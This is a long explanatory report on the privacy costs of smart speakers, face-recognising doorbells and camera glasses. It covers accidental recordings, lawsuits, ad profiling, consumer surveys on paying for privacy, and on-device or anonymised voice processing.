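Manufacturers have a reason to prefer a lower threshold for detecting the wake word, even though it causes more accidental recordings. Owners notice missed commands and may return a speaker that seems unresponsive, but they often won't notice that it has recorded a conversation at dinner. Google lets owners adjust the sensitivity of their speakers and displays. Users can also say "Hey Google, that wasn't for you" to delete what they just said, if they realise the device was recording.

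Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues counted false activations by playing 134 hours of television to popular smart speakers, twice, in Britain and the United States. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020) reports up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. At that rate, a home with four hours of talk or television a day would have nearly four a day. On some devices, one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture a couple of sentences.

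In *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues report more than 1,000 sounds that activate voice assistants by mistake. "Election" activated an Echo, "a city" activated Siri, and "OK, cool" activated Google's assistant. Both studies are six years old, and companies have changed their detectors since. Television also differs somewhat from family conversation. But no detection threshold can prevent every accidental activation, because some people will always say things that sound like the wake word.

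Apple and Google have both settled lawsuits over such recordings while denying wrongdoing. A judge gave final approval to Apple's $95 million settlement in October 2025. An appeal ended that November, and Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gives 23 January 2026 as the approximate payment date. Lawyers had expected claimants to get up to $20 per device. With 2.4 million claims, they got about $8.02 per device, or $40.10 for the maximum of five, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted the Siri recordings it collected before October 2019.

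Google's $68 million settlement pays people mostly for buying devices. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, a claimant gets four points for each Google device she bought, up to three, and one point if Google recorded her by mistake or sent her words to outside reviewers. Someone who bought three devices and was never recorded by mistake therefore gets twelve times as much as someone who bought none but whose private conversation Google sent to an outside reviewer.

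The woman qualifies for a payment if she uses Google Assistant herself or lives with someone who does. A dinner guest who has no such device at home gets nothing, even if the host's smart speaker recorded her more than anyone else. When Rijo reported on the final approval in October 2026, the judge had not yet entered the judgment that would allow payments to begin.

### What Echo requests were worth to advertisers

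Amazon can also learn from the requests people intend to make. Umar Iqbal, the computer scientist who blames a lack of transparency for the distrust of smart speakers, led the best-known study of this. His team released it in 2022 and published it in 2023 as *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*.

The researchers invented nine Echo users, each with one interest, such as fashion, pets, dating or religion. For each user, they installed and talked to 50 popular Alexa skills on that subject. They also set up an Echo user with no set interest for comparison. They then visited websites as each user and recorded how much advertisers bid to show that user an ad. The researchers could see the bids because many websites run these auctions inside the visitor's browser.

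Advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for the invented users with interests as for the comparison user, though typical differences were much smaller. When the researchers asked Amazon for its data on the invented users, they found that it had inferred advertising interests for some of them. Forty-one other companies had matched their own identifiers for the browser with Amazon's, which could help them recognise the same person. The researchers couldn't see what passed between the companies' servers, so they had to infer from the bids that Echo use affected the advertisements.

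Amazon said that much of this was speculation and that it did not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. It acknowledged that its record of a customer ordering paper towels or playing a song through Alexa may influence the advertisements she sees. The study's account and Amazon's are partly compatible, because Amazon could use what it knows to choose or price advertisements without sharing anyone's request. The distinction may not matter much to a customer who asks Alexa about arthritis and then sees advertisements for painkillers. The study tested only the content of requests, so it is not evidence that Amazon infers age or illness from the sound of a voice.

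*Echoes of Privacy* (2025), by Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, suggests that the profiles companies build of voice assistant users can be unreliable. The researchers put 24,530 queries to the assistants of Amazon, Apple and Google over 20 months. They found that a company could label a user before she had said anything, that some labels were wrong, and that changes could take days or weeks to appear. A user who tries to correct her profile may therefore not know whether she has succeeded.

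Amazon has a strong motive to earn more from Alexa, because it lost more than $25 billion on its devices between 2017 and 2021. Reid expects airlines and restaurants to pay Amazon when Alexa+ sends them a customer. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that he saw a role for advertising in Alexa+ conversations. An assistant that books flights needs a lot of information about its user's tastes, and that information could make it more helpful and also better at selling to them.

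### Doorbells that recognise faces

Home cameras added face recognition later than speakers added voice recognition. Amazon's Ring began offering it in December 2025. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, the feature is off until the owner turns it on. The camera then adds anyone whose face is clearly visible within range to a list of "New Faces". If the owner labels a face "Chris", later alerts read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door", and she can search her videos for every visit by Chris.

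Ring computes and stores the faceprints in the cloud. An owner who wants them can't also use Ring's end-to-end encryption, which would keep the company from viewing her videos. In 2023, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after US regulators alleged that its employees and contractors could freely watch customers' private videos. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that it doesn't train its models on these faceprints, and that it would not be able to list every camera that had seen a particular person if the police demanded it.

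Google's Nest cameras have a similar feature for subscribers. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* explains that older models store face data in the cloud and newer ones store it in the camera. Storing the data in the camera protects visitors from a thief who breaks into Google's servers, but it doesn't stop the householder from keeping a named record of who comes to the house. Anyone in the household who uses the app can also open the library of faces.

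Neither company offers its facial recognition features in Illinois, where BIPA would require written consent. Ring also withholds them in Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon. The camera company Wyze bars its own version in Illinois and limits it in several other places. These laws have protected people without anyone having to sue, but only where they apply, so a camera can still take a Chicago courier's faceprint during a delivery in Indiana.

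Face recognition on home cameras also has limited range and accuracy. Ring's sharper cameras recognise faces only up to three or four metres away, and some older ones only up to about two. A stranger on the far pavement may appear in the video but probably won't get a faceprint. A Nest owner writing for 9to5Google complained that his cameras failed to recognise people they saw every day and confused one person with another. Such mistakes are a nuisance in an alert but more serious if the camera is connected to the lock, as the security company ADT has tried. For subscribers to its more expensive plan, Google has since begun using clothing to identify people whose faces aren't visible, so turning away from the camera may no longer prevent recognition.

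### Neighbours, couriers and children

All of these settings belong to an account, which a bystander doesn't have. Google tells camera owners that they might need visitors' consent. An owner can ask her sister beforehand, but by the time she could ask a courier she has never met, the camera has already measured his face. The courier probably doesn't know that the camera can do this.

After Amazon told Senator Edward Markey in 2025 how people could get their face data removed, his office concluded that they would have to ask each camera owner separately, which for a delivery driver could mean hundreds or thousands of homes, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). Amazon's drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in 20 had a camera with face recognition turned on, a driver would encounter at least seven or eight of them on a typical day.

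Asking the owner to delete his profile might not help a delivery driver much, because a Ring camera will add him again as a new face when he brings the next parcel. Ring deletes an unnamed face if the camera doesn't recognise it again within 30 days, but each recognition restarts the 30 days, so someone who delivers every week could stay in the face library indefinitely. Google's help page suggests "mail carrier" as a label for someone whose name the owner doesn't know.

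Children have no more control. Google prevents household members under 13 from opening the face library or changing its settings. This limits what children can do with other people's faces, but the library can still include their own. A ten-year-old visiting a friend can't consent to a faceprint, and her parents may not know that the friend's home uses face recognition.

Smart speakers give visitors slightly more control than cameras do. Anyone in the room can put a Google speaker into Guest Mode by asking it to, and Google then stops saving the conversation to the owner's account. But the visitor has to know the mode exists, and anyone can turn it off again. Asking may also feel rude, because it implies distrust of the host.

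People who live with a device's owner may want privacy from the owner. The holder of an Amazon account can review requests that others have made on her speakers. This history lets a parent supervise a small child, but it can also show a mother that her teenage daughter asked Alexa about contraception. The daughter may worry more about her mother finding out than about Amazon having the request.

### The lawsuits over Nest and Ring

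In June and July 2026, people who had been near Nest cameras filed three suits against Google. Eight Virginians brought the first, and two Californians brought the others. They allege that the cameras measure the face of everyone who comes into view, including children, and compare it with the faces in the owner's library. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that one complaint also accuses Google of not disclosing how long it keeps images of unfamiliar faces. A judge combined the cases in September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, and Google's response was due on 1 December.

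Charles Sigwalt of Virginia had already sued Amazon and Ring over Familiar Faces. In September, the companies asked the court to dismiss his suit. They argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that the cameras had processed their own faces, as Kimery reports in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (2026). They also argued that the plaintiffs were using general state laws to create biometric rights that lawmakers had never approved.

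The first argument could succeed, as a similar one did in *Thele v. Google*, and bystanders will find it hard to answer. The Virginians who sued Google say that they can't tell which cameras scanned them, or when, and that Google designed the system to keep them from finding out. Ring recognizes faces only at short range, so the argument is even harder to answer for someone who only walked past, and a courier who had stood on many doorsteps would probably make a better plaintiff.

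The companies do not offer their face recognition features in Illinois, so the people most likely to have their faceprints taken live in places without a law like that state's. They must rely on broader privacy rights that were not written for doorbell cameras. No court has decided whether either company broke the law.

### Cameras on glasses

Unlike a video doorbell, Meta's camera glasses go wherever their wearer goes, and they look much like ordinary glasses. A small light shows when they are recording, but people may miss it in bright sunlight or not know what it means, and hobbyists have found ways to disable it.

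Wearers have also lost some control. In April 2025, a month after Amazon's change to the Echo, Meta removed the option to stop it from storing what they say to the glasses. It can now keep those recordings for up to a year unless the wearer deletes them, though wearers can still turn off the voice assistant altogether.

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used a pair of Meta's glasses to identify strangers. They streamed video from the glasses to a computer, which ran each face through a public face-search website and then looked up the name. They could greet people on the underground by name within a minute or two, and sometimes had their addresses. The students used existing services and did not release their code. Meta's glasses had no face recognition at the time.

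A 2026 lawsuit accuses Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos for a facial recognition system intended for its smart glasses, according to *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026). If Meta did build such a system, it might name strangers whom the wearer had never met, whereas a doorbell with facial recognition can name only people its owner has already named.

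### Are owners making an informed choice?

Many people have good reasons to want these devices. Someone who can't use her hands can turn on a lamp or call her daughter by speaking. In *Accessibility Came by Accident* (2018), Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater studied 346 reviews of the Echo that mentioned disabled users and interviewed 16 people with visual impairments. They found that the Echo, though designed for convenience, had given some users new independence. A doorbell that says who is outside could do the same for a blind resident, and glasses that read menus aloud are worth far more to her than to a nearby diner who dislikes being filmed.

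The security case for home cameras is weaker than advertisements suggest. Ring once credited its doorbells with a 55% fall in burglaries in part of Los Angeles, but when Mark Harris examined the claim for *MIT Technology Review* in 2018, he found the evidence flimsy. Recordings can help police after a crime, and some owners feel safer with a camera. Face recognition adds little security, since a burglar is unlikely to be someone the owner has registered and can cover his face. Its main benefit is fewer pointless alerts when the owner's children come home.

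Defenders of the devices can say that nobody has to buy one. The companies publish their terms and explain the settings in fairly plain language, and Ring leaves face recognition off until the owner asks for it. On this view, very few people used Amazon's local setting because most customers had weighed their privacy against a better assistant and preferred the assistant.

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). Almost half did not know that the company was keeping their recordings permanently or that they could review them. Only a quarter had ever looked at their recordings, and very few had deleted any. Companies have since publicised these settings more, so owners may know more now. But even an owner who had read everything in 2021 and chosen an Echo Show 10 for its local processing would have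 lost that feature in 2025, and she would have had little bargaining power because she had already paid for the speaker.

The owner can't agree on the courier's behalf, however much she knows about the device. Many of the people in the 2019 survey seemed to understand this, since they were more protective of recordings of children and guests than of their own. A company could reduce the problem and keep the feature by having the doorbell compare each face with those the owner had enrolled, then immediately discard the measurements of anyone who didn't match. The doorbell would still measure the courier's face briefly, but it would not keep him in a list for 30 days. The owner would have to enrol Chris deliberately, perhaps by asking him for a photo, which he could refuse.

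## Does distrust change what people do?

Someone who distrusts a voice or face service can mute it, avoid certain subjects around it, refuse consent, pay for a more private version, leave after a leak, or not buy it at all. All of these are trust costs. Most of the evidence is about what people say they would do, because asking them is much easier than finding out what they actually do.

### People who never buy the device

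Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, interviewed 17 smart-speaker owners and 17 people who had considered getting one but decided against it. Many non-owners saw little use for a speaker or didn't trust the companies. The owners had few worries, but often for poor reasons. Some thought they weren't interesting enough to spy on, or that no company could store so much audio. The researchers left out non-owners whose main reason for not getting a speaker was the price, so the interviews can't show how much distrust reduces sales.

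*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* describes a 2019 survey of 1,160 people by Liao and colleagues, in which users of voice assistants worried less about privacy than non-users and had more confidence in Amazon and Google. Distrustful people may not buy speakers, or people may worry less once they own one. Lau and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Owners in their study trusted the companies mainly because they couldn't use the speakers otherwise. If distrust does keep people from buying speakers, studies of owners leave out the people it affects most.

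In a trade survey reported in *Privacy concerns rise significantly as 1 in 3 consumers cite it* (2020), about a third of consumers gave privacy as a reason to avoid smart speakers. But people who simply have no use for a speaker may also cite privacy when a survey offers it as a reason.

### Muting, deleting and keeping quiet

In a 2019 survey, Malkin and colleagues used a browser extension to play each smart-speaker owner up to five of their own saved recordings. Only 28% of the owners had ever had a privacy concern about their speaker, and 19% had done anything to protect themselves. About 8% had switched off the microphone or unplugged the speaker, usually before a private conversation.

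Deletion was just as rare. Only nine of the 116 owners had ever deleted a recording. After hearing some of their own recordings, though, 52 said they would delete at least one if they had the option. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites another 2019 study, in which 27% of users didn't know they could delete their history and 11% had done it.

Avoiding a subject is harder to measure because it leaves no record. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which some smart-home users said they avoided sensitive topics near their speakers. Many patients in the New York consent survey expected to censor themselves around a scribe, though few refuse one in practice. A patient who finds it awkward to refuse may accept the scribe but avoid some subjects, so a low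 refusal rate doesn't prove that patients speak freely. A clinic could test this by using the scribe in randomly chosen visits, with patients' consent, and comparing how often patients mention alcohol or drugs with and without it.

Khatun and colleagues also tested how people react to learning what their devices send. They gave 35 people software that showed which companies their own home devices were contacting, and gave another 132 people simulated reports. In both groups, people whose devices behaved as they had expected were more satisfied, and satisfied people were more inclined to keep using their devices. In the second group, those most worried about data collection were the most willing to block some of the traffic. But the study measured only what people intended to do, and they might have changed their minds if blocking the traffic had stopped a speaker from playing music.

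### After a leak or a scandal

US searches for "Alexa privacy" peaked in April 2019, when the first reports about Amazon's human reviewers appeared, according to Carnegie Mellon. In the trade survey, the share of US adults who were moderately or very concerned about smart speakers rose from 46% in January 2019 to 53% a year later. Neither result shows how many people stopped using their speakers, which outsiders couldn't count, though Amazon presumably could have.

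Better field data come from a very different service, a dating website for people seeking affairs. *When the Data Are Out* examines how its users behaved after a severe and highly publicised breach. The breach affected everyone at once, leaving no unaffected users for comparison, so the study matched users with others who had joined earlier and compared them at similar stages of membership. It reports that users became less likely to search and send messages, and notably more likely to delete their photos. By the third week there were signs that behaviour was returning to normal.

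If the effect fades that quickly among people whose marriages were at stake, a smart-speaker company can probably expect most of its customers to stay after a leak. But muting a speaker prevents new recordings, while leaving the dating site couldn't undo the breach. Some customers may never return. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes a study in which a third of customers came back after a breach without changing their passwords, and more than half came back after making some changes. Angry customers complained, but frightened ones were more likely to stay away.

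People predict much bigger reactions in surveys. In a 2026 iProov survey of 2,000 people in the United States and Britain, 74% said they would switch banks for guaranteed protection against deepfake fraud, according to InsiderPH's *Deepfakes erode trust, drive consumers to switch banks* (2026). Among people aged 25 to 34, 41% said they would switch immediately, compared with 14% of those 65 or older. iProov sells face verification to banks, so it benefits if banks believe this. The question also described a guarantee that no bank can honestly give, and people could say yes without having to move their salary and direct debits. The survey is evidence that people dislike fraud, but a poor forecast of how many would change banks.

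### What people will pay for privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Each chose six times between hypothetical plans with different prices and data practices. A promise that no human would review their conversations attracted people as much as a price cut of $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of AI training was worth $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, avoiding human review was worth $15.24. Yet only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

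One likely reason for the gap is hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate what one would pay when no money is at stake. To reduce it, Ul Haque and Khan (2025), in *Investigating Users' Decision-making for Data Privacy Controls*, ran a lottery for a smart device worth $30. Entrants chose between winning the device with a year of extra control over their cloud data and winning it with a basic plan and about $10, $20 or $30 in cash.

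| Prize | Chose the privacy plan | Chose the cash | Did not enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor camera (129 people) | 46 (36%) | 78 (60%) | 5 (4%) |
| Light bulb with motion sensor (136 people) | 22 (16%) | 98 (72%) | 16 (12%) |

People were more than twice as likely to choose privacy for a camera as for a light bulb, so they did respond to the risk. But most still valued a year of extra privacy at less than $30. Zou's $11.20 a month comes to $134 a year. The two products differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is a reason to distrust Zou's figure.

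Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, used another method to encourage honest answers. In 2021 they told 130 people that they could earn a discount coupon for a new $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Each person made a series of choices between a $35 coupon for a less private version and a coupon for a more private version, whose value fell from $35 to $10 over the series. Someone who still chose the more private version at $25 but not at $20 valued the extra privacy at $10 to $15. The researchers said they would pick one choice at random and honour it, so lying could leave people with a coupon they didn't want. But the product didn't exist, and everyone received $10 and an explanation instead.

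| Change to the device | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Cloud data no longer identify the owner | $13.31 |
| Data go to nobody, instead of to third parties | $11.80 |
| Data go only to the manufacturer, instead of to third parties | $11.73 |
| Data go to nobody, instead of to the manufacturer | $6.99 |
| No cloud storage, instead of storage that identifies the owner | $6.41 |
| No cloud storage, instead of storage that doesn't identify the owner | −$7.54 |

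These amounts are rough, and they are relative to a baseline change that people valued at almost nothing. Moving from third parties to the manufacturer and then to nobody should be worth as much as moving directly from third parties to nobody, but the two steps total $18.72 and the direct move is worth $11.80.

The last row is the most relevant to local processing. People would pay to keep their identity out of the cloud, but they valued a device less if it had no cloud storage, mainly because they wanted the features. This may help explain why so few Echo owners used Amazon's local setting. The option people valued most is hard to provide for voice recordings, because a voice can identify its owner even after the company removes her name.

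### Why do worried people do so little?

More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on them. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information. The survey asked about five protective tools, such as temporary chats. People who knew the training policy used an average of 0.34 more tools than those who didn't, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using only 0.17 more.

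That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest would add about 0.67 tools, twice as many as knowing the policy would. People may also know the policy because they acted, since someone who opens the settings to turn off training learns the policy in the process.

Hidden settings are still part of the explanation. In the focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), young people complained that settings were hard to find. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), 49% of people who had just seen what Google stored about them named a setting they would change, but only 37% said they would return to review or delete their data. In 2019, two-thirds of smart-speaker owners who knew they could delete their recordings had never done so, and those who explained why said they had nothing that needed deleting.

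Some people aren't very worried. In the lottery, those who took the cash were more likely to think that the device didn't collect enough personal data to justify the plan, and that they could protect themselves. They were not significantly more likely to doubt that the company would keep its promises. This is evidence against resignation, the idea that people give up because they think nothing will work, as the main reason for taking the cash. However, Lau and colleagues found some resignation among speaker owners, and it may also explain why customers return after a breach.

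A lack of alternatives can't explain the lottery results either, because everyone could choose the privacy plan. A lack of choice probably matters more to a patient whose only nearby clinic uses a scribe. Other people think the benefits are worth the risk. *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) found that people were more willing to share a conversation when it wasn't sensitive and the service seemed useful.

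All of these explanations predict that few people will change their settings, so counting those who do can't show which explanations are right. Researchers could test the explanations separately with experiments that change one factor at a time.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Little real concern | People decline a private option even when it is free, works equally well and takes one tap |
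| Hidden settings | Many more people choose privacy when the device asks them during setup |
| Resignation | People start using a setting once they can verify that it works |
| No alternative | People switch when a similar but more private service becomes available |
| Benefits outweigh the risk | People choose privacy until it costs them a feature they like |

A 2021 change to the iPhone came close to testing the second row. Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Refusing took one tap and had no obvious downside, and by most estimates a majority refused. No smart-speaker company has offered such an easy choice about sending recordings to the cloud.

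### Does it matter who has the recording?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people want information to be shared appropriately, not simply kept secret. In her theory of contextual integrity, sharing is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people disclosed the information. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her drinking, but not her employer.

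The theory of contextual integrity describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, such as in confidence or for sale. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) examined which flows people accept, using 3,840 combinations of these factors, including some in which the recipient was the device owner's doctor.

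The theory seems to predict that people will accept a doctor having a recording but object to a vendor having the same one. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, used the theory to interview five older adults who had reported health information through a voice assistant. The participants expressed little worry at first, but raised more specific concerns when asked about particular flows of information. They also didn't know who could access their data. A patient like them may report her symptoms through an Echo without realising that Amazon receives them too.

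Two larger surveys give the prediction some support. Most patients in the New York survey were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe but didn't want the vendor to have their data. In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 412 people in China to rate the privacy risks of home voice assistants from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.66 when data stayed with the provider and 4.85 when they went to another company. One person compared sharing data this way to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house", but the difference in average ratings was small, though statistically significant.

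People also thought it riskier for an assistant to use their location for online shopping than for recommending food. Owners in the 2019 smart-speaker survey objected to a check by a human employee for 31% of their recordings, but to a check by the same company's computer program for only 15%.

Because third parties often want data for advertising, none of these studies cleanly separates objections to the recipient from objections to the purpose. A better experiment would describe the same recording, used only to write a medical note, and vary only whether the clinic or a vendor processed it. The same design could be used for a bank that checks a caller's voice, which none of these studies examined.

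Nissenbaum's theory also explains what people think is right better than what they will tolerate. Most patients accept scribes even though the vendor receives the recording. They may not know about the vendor, or they may see it as part of the clinic, as they would a typing service. Norms can also change as people get used to a practice. Nissenbaum doesn't think habit alone makes a practice acceptable, and would also ask whether it serves the purpose of the setting. A scribe might do that if it helps doctors listen, but not if it makes patients hide their symptoms.

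### When honesty loses customers

People can trust a service that doesn't deserve it. In 2019, many smart-speaker owners wrongly believed that the company kept their recordings only temporarily. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who had heard of ChatGPT but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, and 60% of non-users did the same for Google's Gemini. They were probably judging the brand, since they had little experience of the product.

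A company may lose trust by correcting such beliefs. Emami-Naeini and colleagues showed 50 people three versions of a $60 smart speaker that differed only in their privacy and security labels. One label described strong protection, another described weak protection, and the third listed the details as "not disclosed". People valued the speaker with undisclosed details at about $23 more than the one labelled as having weak protection. Many assumed that a company that disclosed nothing had much the same practices as its competitors.

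This gives companies with bad practices a good reason not to disclose them. A law requiring a label on every speaker would remove the advantage of staying silent and help companies with good practices, since people valued the well-protected speaker at about $34 more than the one with no label.

Telling people the truth about their data can also reassure those who expect the worst. Khatun and colleagues cite a study in which 58% of users thought their smart device's data would be stored forever, when it was actually discarded after a while. But learning more can make people anxious about risks they had never considered. One person in Zhang and colleagues' study realised that data from smart lights could reveal when she slept, and felt "more vulnerable overall".

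A fall in trust doesn't always mean that a service has become worse. A clinic that explains exactly where its recordings go may get fewer patients to agree to be recorded than a clinic that puts up a vague sign, even if both use the same scribe and vendor.

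## Can the recording stay on the device or be disguised before it is sent?

A company can't leak, reuse or hand over a recording that it never received. A device can avoid sending the original recording by doing all the processing itself, or by sending only a transcript, a few measurements of the sound, or a version with the speaker's voice changed. Each of these methods makes some services harder or impossible to provide.

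### Doing all the work on the device

To run on a phone, a model has to fit in the phone's memory. The model's size is the number of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by the bits used to store each one. A billion parameters take up four gigabytes at 32 bits each, but only half a gigabyte at four bits each. Using fewer bits means rounding the parameters, which makes the model less accurate.

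Current phones can transcribe speech on the device. Nishimura (2026), in *I-Parakeet*, ran a speech recogniser on a mid-range phone, with each of its 600 million parameters rounded to eight bits. It transcribed ten seconds of speech in about half a second, used at most about 0.6 gigabytes of memory, and got 5.0% of the words wrong on a standard set of difficult audiobook recordings. A less heavily rounded version got 3.8% wrong, but it took over seven times as long and used more than twice the memory. Rounding may add more errors on everyday speech. In a simulation using volunteers' own recordings, it raised the error rate from 10.6% to 14.7%.

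Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, shrank another 600-million-parameter recogniser from 2.47 to 0.67 gigabytes. The smaller version transcribes people as they talk, about half a second behind, and got 8.2% of words wrong on average across eight collections of recordings. Before the rounding, the average was 7.3%, with 2.3% on clean audiobooks, 11.8% on meetings and 12.6% on companies' earnings calls. A medical consultation probably sounds more like a meeting than an audiobook. The researchers timed their model on 32 cores of a server processor, so their results don't show how fast it would run on a phone.

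Cheaper devices are much slower. *Oído* (2026) describes a 14-megabyte recogniser that runs on a $5 chip. After a 3.7-second spoken command, the user waits at least four seconds for the text, which is a long delay for a task such as turning on a light. A smart speaker would need a faster chip, though not necessarily one as fast as a phone's.

Transcription is also only the first step for many services. An ambient scribe needs a language model to write the note, and a model with 70 billion parameters would take 35 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary phone has. A model with 8 billion parameters would take four gigabytes and could fit, but its drafts might need more correction. A hospital could run the larger model on its own computers, so that the hospital would have the recording but the vendor would not.

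Local processing doesn't guarantee that nothing leaves the device. An app can transcribe a conversation on the phone and then upload the transcript. A company can also withdraw the local option, as Amazon did with its Echo speakers.

### Sending the words without the voice

A company that receives only a transcript can't compute a voiceprint from it, but can still answer a question, set a reminder or draft a medical note. Sending only the transcript therefore preserves most of what people want from a voice assistant.

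But the words can be as private as the voice, and they can help identify the speaker. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) tried to identify people from both the sound of their disguised recordings and their choice of words. The words still helped after the voices were disguised, and they helped more as the attacker collected more recordings. Someone who asks a smart speaker about the same bus every morning may be recognisable from that request alone.

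Software can remove names and addresses from a transcript, but the remaining context may still identify the speaker. In a small town, "My husband, the mayor" identifies a woman without naming anyone. Sending only text also makes mistakes harder to fix. If the device transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, a better model on the server has no audio to recheck. The server also can't check whether the user said the wake word, a check Amazon uses to catch some false activations.

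### Sending a few measurements of the sound

Some services detect sounds other than speech, such as a smoke alarm, breaking glass or a cough, and don't need the words or the voice. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) presents software that would give these services a few dozen measurements of each half-second of sound instead of the recording. The measurements include how loud and how noisy the sound is, and how its energy divides between low and high frequencies.

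The researchers chose measurements to limit what they might reveal about a speaker. They left out pitch and the resonances of the throat and mouth, which distinguish both vowels and speakers. They then tested each remaining measurement for links with gender, age and accent, and removed two more groups of measurements that were too closely linked with gender.

With the final set, a classifier identified 50 kinds of everyday sound with 81.2% accuracy. The researchers also tried to infer speakers' gender, ethnicity and age, choosing among three possible answers each time. They got gender right 30% of the time, ethnicity 31% and age 40%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Before they removed the last two groups, they got gender right 48.6% of the time. Four earlier methods, including one that cuts out speech, revealed considerably more about the speaker.

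This is a good result for an always-on microphone, but the attack was fairly weak. Chhaglani and colleagues used one standard type of classifier, and a determined company could try a larger model or combine hours of measurements from the same home. They checked that no single measurement was closely linked with the resonances that make vowels intelligible, but they didn't try to reconstruct speech, so their test doesn't show what an attacker could learn from all the measurements together.

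When a device sends measurements of a voice instead of the recording, privacy depends more on which measurements it sends than on the absence of audio. A speaker embedding, for example, isn't audio, but it is designed to recognise the speaker.

### Giving the speaker another voice

If a service needs to hear speech, the device can replace the speaker's voice and keep her words. Researchers call this voice anonymisation, which is a generous name, since the result is often not anonymous. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe a typical system that works in three steps:

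1. **Take the speech apart.** The software writes down the sequence of speech sounds and measures the length, pitch and loudness of each one. It also computes an embedding of the speaker's voice.
2. **Replace what identifies the speaker.** A neural network invents an embedding for a person who doesn't exist. If its cosine similarity to the real one is 0.7 or higher, the software rejects it as too close. The software also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4.
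3. **Put it back together.** A speech synthesiser reads out the original sounds, with their original lengths, in the invented voice.

The bank customer in the earlier example had the embedding (2, 1, 2). The software would reject (2, 2, 1) as a replacement because its similarity to hers is 0.89, but could accept (1, −2, 2), whose similarity is 0.44. If she spoke a vowel at a pitch of 200 hertz, the new voice would speak it at between 120 and 280 hertz.

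Other systems leave out the pitch and loudness, turning the speech into ordinary text that a synthesiser reads out. This hides the speaker best but loses the most expression, as a 2024 competition showed. An attacker tried to match disguised recordings to speakers, and a perfect disguise would give an equal error rate of 50%, the same as guessing. Software was also used to transcribe the disguised speech and sort it into four emotions, for which guessing would score 25%.

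| Speech | Attacker's equal error rate | Words wrong | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Converted to text, then read out | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |
| Random mix of that method and a gentler one | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Voice blended from several other speakers | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

The loss of emotion is uneven. After the text method, the software recognised almost none of the sad recordings as sad. That wouldn't matter for a pizza order, but a therapist listening to a disguised session might miss a patient's sadness.

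The word error rates are encouraging, but they come from recordings of people reading audiobooks in quiet rooms. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that disguising noisy, spontaneous speech can distort the words, and that the competition's systems were designed for one speaker at a time. A consultation in which a patient and her son interrupt each other would be much harder to disguise.

### Attackers who know the method

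How well a disguise protects a speaker depends on what the attacker knows about it. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) distinguishes an "ignorant" attacker, who has trained a recognition model only on undisguised speech, from a "semi-informed" one, who knows which disguise the speaker used. The semi-informed attacker runs thousands of recordings through the same software and trains a model on the results, so that it learns to recognise whatever traces of the speaker the disguise leaves behind.

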